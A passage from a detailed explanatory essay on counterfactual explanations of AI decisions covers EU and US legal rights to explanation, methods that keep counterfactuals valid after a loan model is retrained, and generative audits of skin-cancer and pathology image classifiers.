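Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. People can ask whoever uses certain high-risk systems to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk). Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so Article 86 could help someone whose loan a bank employee refused after looking at a score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it would add little for CK. A commentary from AlgoSoc argues that this restriction may limit its practical effect.

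It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them, to 2 December 2027 for the group that covers credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment leaves all other dates unchanged. On that reading, the right has applied since August 2026.

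Even so, a refused applicant might struggle to use it. The amended Article 111 (text on EUR-Lex) exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed rules begin, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts private lenders for every credit model they use today. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

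The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes took effect, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027. The Vienna ruling may also influence other laws. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to the explanations required by the EU's Consumer Credit Directive because the two laws use similar wording, though it acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

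In the United States, by contrast, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Stating that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders generally give no more than four reasons, such as card balances that are too high relative to credit limits.

A reason of this kind identifies a factor but not an amount. The refused applicant in the toy loan model might be told "income too low", whereas a counterfactual would add that 0.5 more income would have been enough. Still, the American rule would have given CK more information than she received, since "equal weighting" doesn't identify any principal reason.

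### Understanding, contesting and recourse

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell intended counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Almost any valid counterfactual helps somewhat with understanding, because it identifies a change that would have changed the decision. Contesting a decision or getting a better one demands more of the counterfactual.

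The Court of Justice based its ruling on the purpose of letting people contest decisions, but the GDPR gives little detail about how contesting should work. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) quotes a description of the right as "barely articulated". In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) suggest a workable standard, under which the person needs information that shows a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but does not have to prove that the decision was wrong.

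Counterfactuals meet this standard most easily in cases of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to use this counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview. They are right, because if changing race alone flips the decision, the decision depends on race, however far the counterfactual is from his actual application. Minimality mattered in the law student's case because the test score changed along with race.

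Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. An applicant might need to be both white and a man to get a job interview, with neither change enough by itself. Three yes-or-no attributes give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023. The company also has an interest in choosing a harmless counterfactual, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, whose work Huang and Grote discuss, call "explanation hacking". The Vienna expert gave sex as an example of the data that might lie behind CK's score. If the company told her only about her address, she would not find out whether a man with the same record would have got the contract.

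Spotting some mistakes takes knowledge that a counterfactual doesn't supply. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. The model may have picked up a real link between vegan diets and iron deficiency, but he has thalassaemia, which in their example leaves him with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

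Access to the full record is better than a counterfactual for finding clerical errors. In another of their examples, a bank rejects a mortgage applicant because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. Showing her the whole record would always expose it, and the GDPR already gives her access to her data.

A counterfactual meant for recourse must describe changes a person can make, such as paying off a debt, but grounds for a complaint often involve traits that are hard to change, such as race or age. One counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes, and a company that sends only advice people can act on may leave out evidence of discrimination.

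In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) criticise counterfactuals even as advice. They object that both counterfactuals and American-style reasons highlight a few factors and withhold the rest. They argue that the advice works only if changing an entry on a form corresponds to something the applicant can do, and that it ignores the harm the change could do in other parts of her life. They also point to a paradox about autonomy, because an explanation is supposed to leave the choice to the applicant, but to suggest a suitable change the lender must either learn a great deal about her life or decide for her what is easy.

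Sullivan and Kasirzadeh raise the more basic objection that recourse makes it the applicant's job to change even when the decision was wrong. Recourse also gives lenders a way to steer people's behavior.

Defenders of recourse reply that advice has value even if it doesn't settle whether a decision was fair. In Huang and Grote's account, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if institutions are predictable and unfavorable decisions can be put right. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien think recourse gives people real options, provided the suggestions are varied and achievable. These arguments support offering recourse in addition to a way to contest decisions, but they don't resolve the complaint about wrongful decisions.

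Huang and Grote's own proposal is the best answer to the autonomy paradox. They would let people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a case worker to help them choose. CK could then ask about her sex, her age or a new address without telling the company why. The number is limited because answers can reveal the model or other people's data. A company with a formula as simple as the toy loan model's could allow only a few questions before the answers revealed the formula.

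Advice also takes time to follow, and other things change in the meantime. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who assumes that her counterfactual will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model it may not, even if the model hasn't changed, and the bank may well have retrained it by then.

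## Loan models after retraining: whether a counterfactual stays true

The refused applicant in the toy loan model had an income of 1 and a debt of 3. Suppose she follows the smallest counterfactual exactly, raising her income to 1.4 and cutting her debt to 2.8, and applies again a year later. By then the bank has retrained its model on newer customers, which changed the weights on income and debt from 2 and −1 to 1.9 and −1.1. Her score is now 1.9 × 1.4 − 1.1 × 2.8 = −0.42, so the bank refuses her again.

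The counterfactual is still true of the old model. It failed as advice because it placed the applicant exactly on the old decision boundary, where even a tiny shift in the weights could get her rejected again. Researchers call a counterfactual robust if it stays valid when the model changes.

### How often retraining breaks a counterfactual

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on six datasets, three of them about credit. For each dataset, they trained a base network and computed counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and another 100 keeping the starting weights but removing one randomly chosen training example. Neither change gives a bank a reason to treat an applicant differently.

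Retrained networks often reversed the decision on a counterfactual. For counterfactuals that minimise the summed distance, retraining with a new seed reversed the decision 43% of the time on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit lines, 56% on German credit data and 78% on Taiwanese credit defaults. Removing one training example reversed it 30%, 41% and 30% of the time, respectively. The highest rate was 94%, on a medical dataset about seizures.

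Going further past the boundary helps a counterfactual stay valid after retraining in a linear model, which has only one boundary to get away from. But Black and colleagues prove that even in a network with one hidden layer, moving away from one part of the boundary can bring a point closer to another part. In their regressions, distance explained 17% of the variation in failure rates on HELOC and at most 6% on the other datasets. On the Taiwanese data, one method's counterfactuals lay 2.65 from the original on average and failed 72% of the time when the model was retrained with new seeds, while another's lay 0.75 away and failed 24% of the time.

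Stable counterfactuals did tend to lie further away than the minimum, so some extra distance seems necessary, but it has to be in the right direction. Stable Neighbor Search, the method the paper proposes, starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks within a fixed radius for the point x′ that maximises

∫₀¹ p(t·x′) dt

Here p is the model's probability of approval, and t·x′ is the point a fraction t of the way from the all-zero input to x′. The integral is the average probability along that line, which the program estimates from ten points. If x′ is on a narrow peak of approval, the probability is high only near the end of the line, so the average is low. A point deep inside a broad region of approval has a higher average. As with integrated gradients, the result depends on the baseline, which here is the all-zero input.

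The method is based on a theorem about networks in which only the last layer is retrained. The theorem limits how much the gradients can change but not the failure rate, so the evidence for the method is experimental. When the search started from the summed-distance counterfactuals, the failure rate under new seeds fell to zero on HELOC, 7% on the German data and 4% on the Taiwanese data. The average Euclidean distance rose from 0.24 to 1.71, from 1.33 to 3.40 and from 1.56 to 3.50, respectively.

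### A guarantee from bounds on the weights

In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) assume that retraining moves each weight by at most δ. They check whether a counterfactual holds in the worst case, which would prove that it holds after any such retraining.

With δ = 0.1 in the toy model, the weight on income lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and the weight on debt between −1.1 and −0.9. For anyone with positive income and debt, the lowest possible score is 1.9 × income − 1.1 × debt. The smallest counterfactual, with an income of 1.4 and a debt of 2.8, fails the check because its lowest possible score is −0.42. The nearest point that passes has an income of about 1.55 and a debt of about 2.68. It is 0.64 from the original application, compared with 0.447 for the smallest counterfactual, and every model within the bounds would approve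 it.

Each unit's output becomes a range, which feeds into the ranges of the next layer. A solver then looks for the lowest possible final score, using a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU unit is on. If the lowest score still means approval, the counterfactual is certified. Otherwise, the program can allow a larger distance and try again. Another version, RNCE, searches the training data for the nearest real person who passes the check.

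Jiang and colleagues describe an optional second check, which tests whether every model within the bounds would refuse the original application. In the toy example they all would, since the highest possible score is 2.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.6. This may be the more important check for an auditor, because if it fails, a slightly different set of weights might have approved the unchanged application.

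The guarantee holds only if the model's weights move by no more than δ. When a lender fine-tunes its model on a little new data, it can measure how far the weights move. When it retrains from scratch, the weights can end up arbitrarily far away, so no bound is realistic. For that case, the paper sets δ by trial, raising it until every counterfactual for a set of test applicants stays valid on a group of retrained models. On HELOC, a δ of 0.02 was enough. The proof still covers only weights within 0.02 of the old ones, so the counterfactuals' validity after full retraining is an experimental finding.

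On HELOC, the ordinary nearest counterfactuals had an average summed distance of 0.014 and were valid on 22% of the retrained networks. Certified counterfactuals from the same search were valid on all of the retrained networks, at a distance of 0.031 for δ = 0.02 and 0.049 for a larger δ measured by fine-tuning. RNCE returns real people as counterfactuals, and these were further away, at 0.083 and 0.150. Certification requires the network's weights, and RNCE requires the training data as well. Certification is also slow, because the underlying problem is NP-complete. Finding RNCE counterfactuals for 20 applicants took 33 seconds with the smaller δ and 11 minutes with the larger one.

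### A guarantee from similar predictions

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, object to measuring change by the weights. Two networks can have very different weights and make nearly the same predictions; doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it, for instance, changes no output. They define a "naturally-occurring" model change by three assumptions about the models that retraining might produce:

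- At every point, their outputs average out to the old model's output.
- No model's output changes by more than γ per unit of distance.
- Where there are real data, their outputs vary little from one model to the next.

To measure the Stability of a counterfactual x, a program draws k random points x₁, …, xₖ around it from a normal distribution with variance σ² and computes

R = (1/k) Σ [m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖]

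where m is the old model's probability of approval. The reasoning behind the formula is short. The new model's output at x can't be lower than its output at a nearby point xᵢ minus γ times the distance between them. Averaging this over all k points gives a lower limit for the new model's output at x. Nobody knows the new model's outputs yet, but since retrained models average out to the old one, the old outputs can take their place, at the cost of a small error ε. The new model's output at x is then at least R − ε, with probability at least

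1 − exp(−kε² / 8(γₘ + γ)²σ²)

where γₘ is the old model's own limit on its rate of change. If R − ε is at least 0.5, the new model will probably approve the applicant.

The replacement step needs a further assumption because the bank will use one retrained model, not the average of many. The theorem assumes that each new model's average output around the counterfactual is within ε/2 of the old model's. This assumption is close to what the guarantee is supposed to establish, and sampling more points does not make it true.

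The distance penalty can also rule out every counterfactual. Hamman and colleagues used σ² = 0.01 with inputs scaled from 0 to 1. With 20 inputs, roughly the number in HELOC, the random points lie about 0.44 from the counterfactual on average. If γ is 1, R can't exceed 0.56, even where the old model gives approval a probability of 1. If γ is 2, R can't exceed 0.12, which is too low for any counterfactual to qualify.

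γ is seldom known, so the experiments replace γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|, the difference in the old model's outputs. The theorem doesn't cover this version, but it works well. On HELOC, the nearest counterfactuals by Euclidean distance were valid on 13.5% of networks retrained with new starting weights, and their average distance was 0.11. Moving them until they passed a Stability threshold raised validity to 98.5% and the average distance to 0.29. On the German data, a similar gain in validity raised the summed distance from 1.42 to 4.81.

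No such guarantee can cover deliberate changes to the model. The same paper proves that for any counterfactual, someone could build a new model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but refuses the application the counterfactual describes.

### Which kind of retraining

Each of these methods was designed for one kind of change. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight methods on the same set of changes. They made 200 altered versions of each base network, using new seeds, resampled data, added or deleted data, flipped labels, different training settings, different architectures and small random weight shifts. The table gives their results for HELOC. The third column is the share of requests that produced a counterfactual still valid after the change, averaged over all the altered models. Distance is the average change per input, mostly in median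 absolute deviations.

| Method | How it chooses a counterfactual | Still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | Close to the original | 52.0% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | Survives random shifts of the weights | 93.8% | **0.363** |
| Nearest neighbour | Nearest approved person in the data | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| BetaRCE | Survives on a sample of retrained models | 97.7% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | Passes the interval check | 99.2% | 0.948 |
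| RobX, balanced | High, steady approval nearby | **100.0%** | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher threshold | **100.0%** | 1.367 |

On a breast-cancer dataset, counterfactuals from APΔS stayed valid 94% of the time under small weight shifts but only 11% of the time under new seeds. Small weight shifts are the mildest change in the benchmark, altering 0.95% of predictions on average, compared with 4.6% for new seeds and 4.9% for resampled data. When Kostrzewa and Zięba set the bounds for APΔS from independently trained networks, the bounds were 80 to 100 times wider, and the method found no counterfactuals in a small trial.

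RNCE did well under every kind of change, although its certificate covers only small weight shifts. This is probably because its check selects people whom the model approves by a comfortable margin, and that margin also helps against other changes. RobX, an earlier method related to Stability, did best.

Stability did less well in a test with harsher changes. In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) consider every model whose training loss is within a small tolerance of the best. These models form the Rashomon set, which they approximate by an ellipsoid in weight space that is long in the directions where the data hardly constrain the weights and short in the others. For a linear model, this gives a formula for the worst-case score, and they prove that a wider tolerance always requires a larger change from the applicant. For networks, they vary only the last layer.

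In these experiments, a counterfactual counts as robust only if it remains valid on every test model. On FICO's credit data, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals were robust to random retraining, at an average distance of 3.53. The interval method's were also all robust, at an average distance of 4.00, compared with 83% of the Stability method's, at 3.12. When the test models came from adversarial changes to the weights, the rates were 100% for ElliCE, 96% for the interval method and 0% for Stability. Hamman and colleagues did not claim that Stability protects against such changes, but a lender that wants this protection will have to ask applicants to change more.

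*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a method that lets the user adjust the trade-off. The method trains a group of plausible models once, and the user then sets the minimum average probability of approval across the group.

### One training run and the evidence about a person

Retraining with a new seed can also produce a different counterfactual. Suppose that income and savings almost always rise together in the bank's records. One training run may put most of the weight on income and another on savings, and both models will predict past repayments equally well. For an applicant who is low on both, the first model's counterfactual would be a higher income and the second's would be higher savings. Each counterfactual is true of its own model, but the bank can't tell from its records whether income or savings matters for repayment.

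Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) found that SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, gave different answers for equally accurate credit models, and sometimes even ranked the inputs in a different order. So if a model would have approved an applicant with less debt, an auditor can't conclude that her debt is what makes her a bad risk. The counterfactual describes the model from one training run, and the evidence about her may support several other models.

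A good reply is that the bank refused her using this model, not another it might have trained, so she is entitled to know how this model behaves. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, including Wachter and Russell (2026), defend "model relativism", the principle that explanations should depend on the specific model and bring out the differences between equally accurate ones. The paper is about feature-importance scores, but the principle applies equally well to counterfactuals. If one of two equally accurate models uses race and the other doesn't, an explanation common to both would hide the difference an auditor is looking for. The Court of Justice's reference in the Vienna case to the procedure "actually applied" also suggests explaining the model that made the decision.

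The reply settles what the explanation should be about, but it doesn't make the reason a good one. If a different seed would have turned a refusal into an approval, the applicant can fairly complain that chance decided her case, and an accurate account of the model that produced the refusal doesn't answer that complaint. By Kostrzewa and Zięba's figures, a new seed alone changes about one decision in 22.

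If the lender keeps the old model and its training data, an auditor can run the counterfactual on that model to check whether it was true when the lender gave it. The auditor can also retrain the model many times with new seeds to see how many versions would have refused the same applicant, and whether their counterfactuals change the same inputs. If nearly all the versions refuse her and lowering her debt nearly always reverses the decision, the reliance on debt comes from the data and the training method rather than from chance in a single run. That reliance could still be a mistake that all the versions share.

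### Different searches on the same model

Counterfactuals can disagree even without retraining. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists widely varying results from ten counterfactual algorithms for a single applicant in an Australian credit dataset. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) attributes such disagreement largely to the algorithms optimising different qualities, such as closeness, realism or the number of inputs changed.

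Sensitivities have the same weakness. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to one network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. The plain gradient ranked a family history score first, while SHAP ranked glucose first. Two of the other methods counted body mass index as evidence for diabetes, but SHAP counted it as evidence against.

This disagreement is easier to handle than disagreement caused by retraining, because the counterfactuals can all be true together. But it also makes explanation hacking easier, since a lender with ten valid counterfactuals can show the one that makes it look best. Requiring lenders to commit to an algorithm and its settings before they see any applications would remove much of that freedom.

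A counterfactual audit would not help if the lender had designed the model to mislead. In *Counterfactual explanations can be manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard, Lakkaraju and Singh built models that look fair under such audits while treating groups unequally.

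## Five skin-cancer classifiers: auditing with altered images

A classifier receives a photograph of a mole as about 150,000 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). The smallest change to those numbers that flips the decision is usually an adversarial example that nobody can interpret. Auditors therefore look for changes that keep the photograph realistic, such as a darker mole or pinker skin, and usually train a second neural network to make them.

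In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used altered images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it.

| Classifier | Origin | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Dermoscopic and clinical |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has approval in Europe | Clinical |
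| Scanoma | Phone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Reduced copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

Doctors take dermoscopic photographs through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and clinical photographs with an ordinary camera. The audit tested every classifier on both kinds, using 20,260 dermoscopic and 889 clinical images, although some classifiers had been trained on only one kind.

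The method uses gradients, so the researchers needed each classifier's weights. They got the apps' weights by unpacking the Android installation files. Several other developers refused to share their weights, and ModelDerm's developers refused to share those of the later version. The winner of the SIIM-ISIC competition averaged 90 networks, too many to analyse, so the researchers retrained three similar ones. Their SIIM-ISIC results therefore come from a model similar to the winner rather than the winner itself.

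Accuracy varied widely. None of the five did well on a further 282 photographs, the only set known not to overlap with any classifier's training data. This set included more dark skin and rare conditions than the other two sets.

### Training a generator against each classifier

The researchers adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which uses a generative adversarial network. This consists of two networks with opposing goals: a generator alters photographs, and a discriminator tries to tell the altered ones from real ones. The classifier under audit stays fixed throughout. The generator receives a photograph and a target score between 0.05 (benign) and 0.95 (malignant), and training reduces the sum

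L_GAN + L_f + 3 L_rec

- L_GAN is high when the discriminator can tell that the image is generated.
- L_f is high when the classifier's score for the image misses the target.
- L_rec is high when the generator, given the altered image and the original score, fails to restore the original photograph.

L_rec keeps the altered image close to the original, as distance does in the 2017 method. A generator that swapped the mole for a different one could not reconstruct the first, so it has to keep most of the photograph intact. The earlier version of the method gave this term a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues found the resulting changes too faint and lowered the weight until they could see a difference, so the size of the changes partly depends on what they could see.

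For each photograph, the generator made a "benign" version aimed at a score of 0.05 and a "malignant" version aimed at 0.95. In one example, Scanoma scored the original at 0.82 and the two versions at 0.08 and 0.94. These counterfactuals are valid but not minimal, because the decision threshold was 0.5 and a much smaller change would have flipped the decision. They show how images scored as clearly benign differ from images scored as clearly malignant.

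The audit compares the two altered versions with each other because a generator introduces unintended changes of its own. If it slightly blurs every image, someone comparing the benign version with the original might conclude that blur makes a lesion look benign to the classifier. The malignant version is equally blurred, so blur does not differ between the two altered versions. This comparison does not remove flaws that appear in only one of them.

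The researchers trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and kind of photograph. Training each generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor.

### What the dermatologists noticed

A pair of images was included only if the classifier put the two versions on opposite sides of its threshold and the dermatologists saw no obvious artefacts. A photograph also had to meet these criteria for all five classifiers. This left 92 clinical photographs, and the researchers used 100 dermoscopic ones to have a similar number, making 960 pairs, one per photograph for each classifier. The set allows a fair comparison of the classifiers, but it contains only photographs that all five generators could alter convincingly.

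Two of the paper's authors, dermatologists with six years' experience each, examined the pairs independently. The software mixed pairs from the different classifiers and randomised which version appeared on the left. For each pair, the dermatologists said which image looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team grouped these descriptions into a standard list that the dermatologists could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take one person about 24 hours.

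Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of photograph, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The darker version was nearly always the malignant one, which matches how dermatologists judge lesions. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic photographs, which it had never trained on. Also in line with medical practice, malignant versions tended to have more colours in the lesion, and those for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD often had irregular pigment networks.

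The skin around the lesion changed too, and here the classifiers differed more:

- Brown spots went with benign versions for some classifiers and malignant versions for others.
- Hair usually went with benign versions in dermoscopic photographs, but sometimes with malignant ones in clinical photographs.
- More prominent skin grooves went with benign versions for Scanoma and ModelDerm and rarely appeared for the rest.
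- Pinker skin went in different directions for different classifiers. It differed most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of dermoscopic pairs.
- Darker surrounding skin went with malignant versions and was the second most common difference in clinical photographs.

The pinkness often covered the whole image evenly, which suggests it came from lighting or camera settings. In *More than skin deep*, an article about the audit from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave called such associations spurious and said nobody would want them to influence a diagnosis.

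The effect of hair is harder to explain. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior authors, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might contain many melanomas on hairy skin. That would fit the cases where hair made an image look malignant to a classifier, but in the dermoscopic images hair mostly had the opposite effect. Hair also indicates where on the body a lesion is, which could be medically relevant. An auditor can't determine from the altered images alone why hair affects the classifiers, and would need the training data, which the makers of the two apps have not published.

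The researchers measured agreement between the dermatologists and each classifier with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less than that. The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers about which image in a pair looked more malignant. ModelDerm was again the exception, with negative values on dermoscopic photographs and poor agreement on clinical ones. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists on both types of photograph, even though other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier that responds to the same visible changes as a doctor can therefore be less accurate than one that responds to different changes.

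The researchers also tried three kinds of saliency map, which highlight the most influential parts of an image, but learned little except that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion. The lesion's darkness, number of colours and texture all occupy the same pixels, so a saliency map can't show which of them affected the classification.

### Changing the colour of real photographs

The effect of pinkness was one of the few findings that the researchers could test without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs by a fixed amount and recorded how each classifier's score changed. The scores moved in the same directions as they had with the altered pairs. For example, a pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's malignancy scores and raised Scanoma's.

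This is much better evidence than the pairs alone, because nothing else in the photographs changed. It also shows that how often a feature differs between pairs is a poor guide to how strongly it affects a classifier. SIIM-ISIC had the most pairs that differed in pinkness, but DeepDerm had the largest average response to the colour shift, a fall of 0.17. The frequency depends on how readily the generator changes a feature and how easily a dermatologist notices it, as well as on the classifier.

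The audit shows that tint, which has no medical meaning, changes the output and in which direction, but not how often it decides a real patient's result. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall of 0.17 would change a score of 0.6 from malignant to benign, but a score of 0.8 would remain malignant. The researchers reported average changes in score, not the number of diagnoses that flipped, and they chose the size of the shift by eye to be visible but plausible. To estimate how many patients are affected, an auditor would need to know how much lighting varies between real users' photographs, then apply that variation and count the changed decisions.

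Most of the other features never got a direct test. No existing tool could reliably add an irregular pigment network without altering something else.

Darker surrounding skin was the most worrying finding, since it could mean that a classifier rates darker-skinned patients as more likely to have melanoma. But the generator may have been imitating dim lighting, or mixing lighting with skin tone. DeGrave (2024) revisits the audit in the dissertation *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* and describes an attempt to separate the two by changing the brightness of real clinical photographs in three ways. Three ways of changing the colour had given consistent results, but the conclusions about brightness varied considerably with the method, so the question about skin tone remains open. Lighting could also put darker-skinned patients at a disadvantage indirectly, because camera makers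 often tune exposure and colour for light skin.

### Did the generator or the classifier cause the change?

An altered photograph differs from its counterpart in several ways at once. The classifier's scores show that these differences together change the decision, but not that each one contributes. Freiesleben's loan applicant had the same problem when her counterfactual changed her gender along with her salary. The image generator learned from real photographs in which features occur together, so it may add one feature only because it usually accompanies another.

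DeGrave and colleagues tested for this by training a classifier on photographs without any added marks, so it had no reason to depend on a red dot in the corner. They then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training data. The original version of Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration altered the dot when it changed a lesion from benign to malignant. An auditor would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used the dot.

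The discriminator caused the problem. In the original method, it compares each altered image with real images that received the target score. If all the high-scoring photographs contain a dot, an image without one looks fake, so the generator learns to add it. The researchers' version compares altered images with real photographs of every kind, so a malignant version no longer has to share features with other malignant photographs that don't affect the classifier's score. With this change, the generator did not change the dot.

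The test covers only one artificial mark, which is easy to leave out. But melanin, redness and lighting are physically mixed in the same pixels, so it could be hard for a generator to change one without changing the others. The researchers also retrained a generator for Scanoma several times and found that the main differences persisted. This makes it less likely that the differences were an accident of training, but retraining can't detect a bias that every generator of this design shares.

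Such a bias can also hide a feature that the classifier uses. DeGrave's dissertation notes that similar generators struggle with large changes in shape, so the audit may have missed that a classifier depended on lesion size. Dermatologists may also overlook patterns that have no name in medicine. The 2023 paper said that classifiers based their decisions on irregular pigment networks, but the dissertation more cautiously reports only that the altered images displayed them.

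Changing one feature at a time would make the evidence clearer. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) uses StylEx, a generator whose internal settings each tend to control one visible attribute. The program raises or lowers each setting, measures how much the classifier's output changes, and keeps the settings that often change it by more than 0.15. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then tries to interpret those settings.

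In eye photographs, the panel found that makeup affected a classifier's prediction of low haemoglobin. In chest X-rays, underexposure affected predictions of abnormality. Lang and colleagues present such findings as hypotheses for further research. One setting may still change two features that usually occur together, but the auditor can measure each setting's effect separately from the others.

### Moving tissue images along the gradient

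In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) replaced the adversarial generator with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. Their tool, MoPaDi, works on microscope slides of tumours, which software cuts into small square tiles.

An encoder compresses each tile into a feature vector z of 512 numbers. The diffusion model can rebuild the tile from this vector and a noise pattern that preserves the remaining detail. The classifier takes feature vectors as input, so the program can find the direction in which they would have to move:

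ẑ = z + αd, where d = ∇s(z)

Here s(z) is the classifier's raw score for the target class, d is the gradient of that score, and α sets the size of the step, apart from a fixed scaling factor. The diffusion model then turns the new vector ẑ into an image. The step is the same kind as in the toy loan model, but it changes features the encoder learned instead of named inputs such as income. Increasing α gradually produces a series of images in which a pathologist can see the tissue change.

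At the largest steps, nearly all tiles flipped: 98.8% for a classifier of two lung cancers, 100% for two liver cancers and about 97% for two breast cancers. The researchers had chosen the step sizes in preliminary tests by increasing α until most tiles flipped, so high rates were to be expected. They show that the method can reach the other class, but not that a small change is enough.

Flipping the prediction for one tile also doesn't necessarily change the patient's diagnosis, because these classifiers combine many tiles to reach it. The flip rates describe what the classifier would predict from one tile alone. MoPaDi altered only the five most influential tiles on each slide, each separately.

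Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different shades, and a classifier can learn the shade instead of the disease. Žigutytė and colleagues checked for this in a classifier that predicts microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, in bowel cancer. From each pair of original and new tiles, they made two hybrids by swapping the staining and keeping the tissue structure unchanged.

Suppose new staining alone raises the score by 1, new structure alone raises it by 7, and both together raise it by 9. The two effects add up to 8, so 1 point comes from the combination. The method splits that point equally, so staining gets 1.5 and structure gets 7.5.

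Across 108 patients, the median rise in the score for instability was 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from staining (medians need not add up exactly). Structure contributed more than staining in every patient. Software can't separate colour from structure perfectly, so the split is approximate, but the gap is large enough that staining is unlikely to be the main cause of these flips. The classifier was mediocre, with an accuracy score (AUC) of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, so the images are better evidence about what it had learned than about the biology of the disease.

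Three pathologists and a trainee also tried to tell real tiles from generated ones. They mistook 41.7% of the generated tiles for real ones.

In separate reviews, pathologists recorded which features appeared or disappeared as tiles changed class. When bowel tumour tiles moved towards instability, glands disappeared and the cells formed solid sheets, changes that pathologists already associate with the condition. In the lung tests, some tiles flipped from squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma while keeping features of the squamous type. This may be the more useful result for an auditor, because it suggests that the classifier relied more on other features than on those a pathologist would expect to matter.

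MoPaDi has the generator problem too. Žigutytė and colleagues trained three further bowel-cancer classifiers on features from other models, and the altered tiles shifted all three in the intended direction, so the changes are not just quirks of MoPaDi's encoder. But the other classifiers' scores would also shift if the generator added a feature that they had learned to use and the original classifier had not. Their agreement shows that the altered tiles resemble the target class, but it doesn't show that the original classifier relied on every visible change.

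Flow-based generators raise a similar difficulty. A flow is a network that moves data points smoothly from one distribution to another. *LeapFactual* (2025) uses a flow that takes the class label into account. It moves an image backwards under its current label, which removes features of that class, then forwards under another label, which adds features of the new one. This needs no gradients from the classifier, so an auditor with only black-box access could use it. The method is also meant to produce counterfactuals that belong to the new class even where the classifier's boundary is wrong. That is useful for making new training data, but an auditor often wants to see where the boundary is wrong.

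### Counterfactuals without a generator

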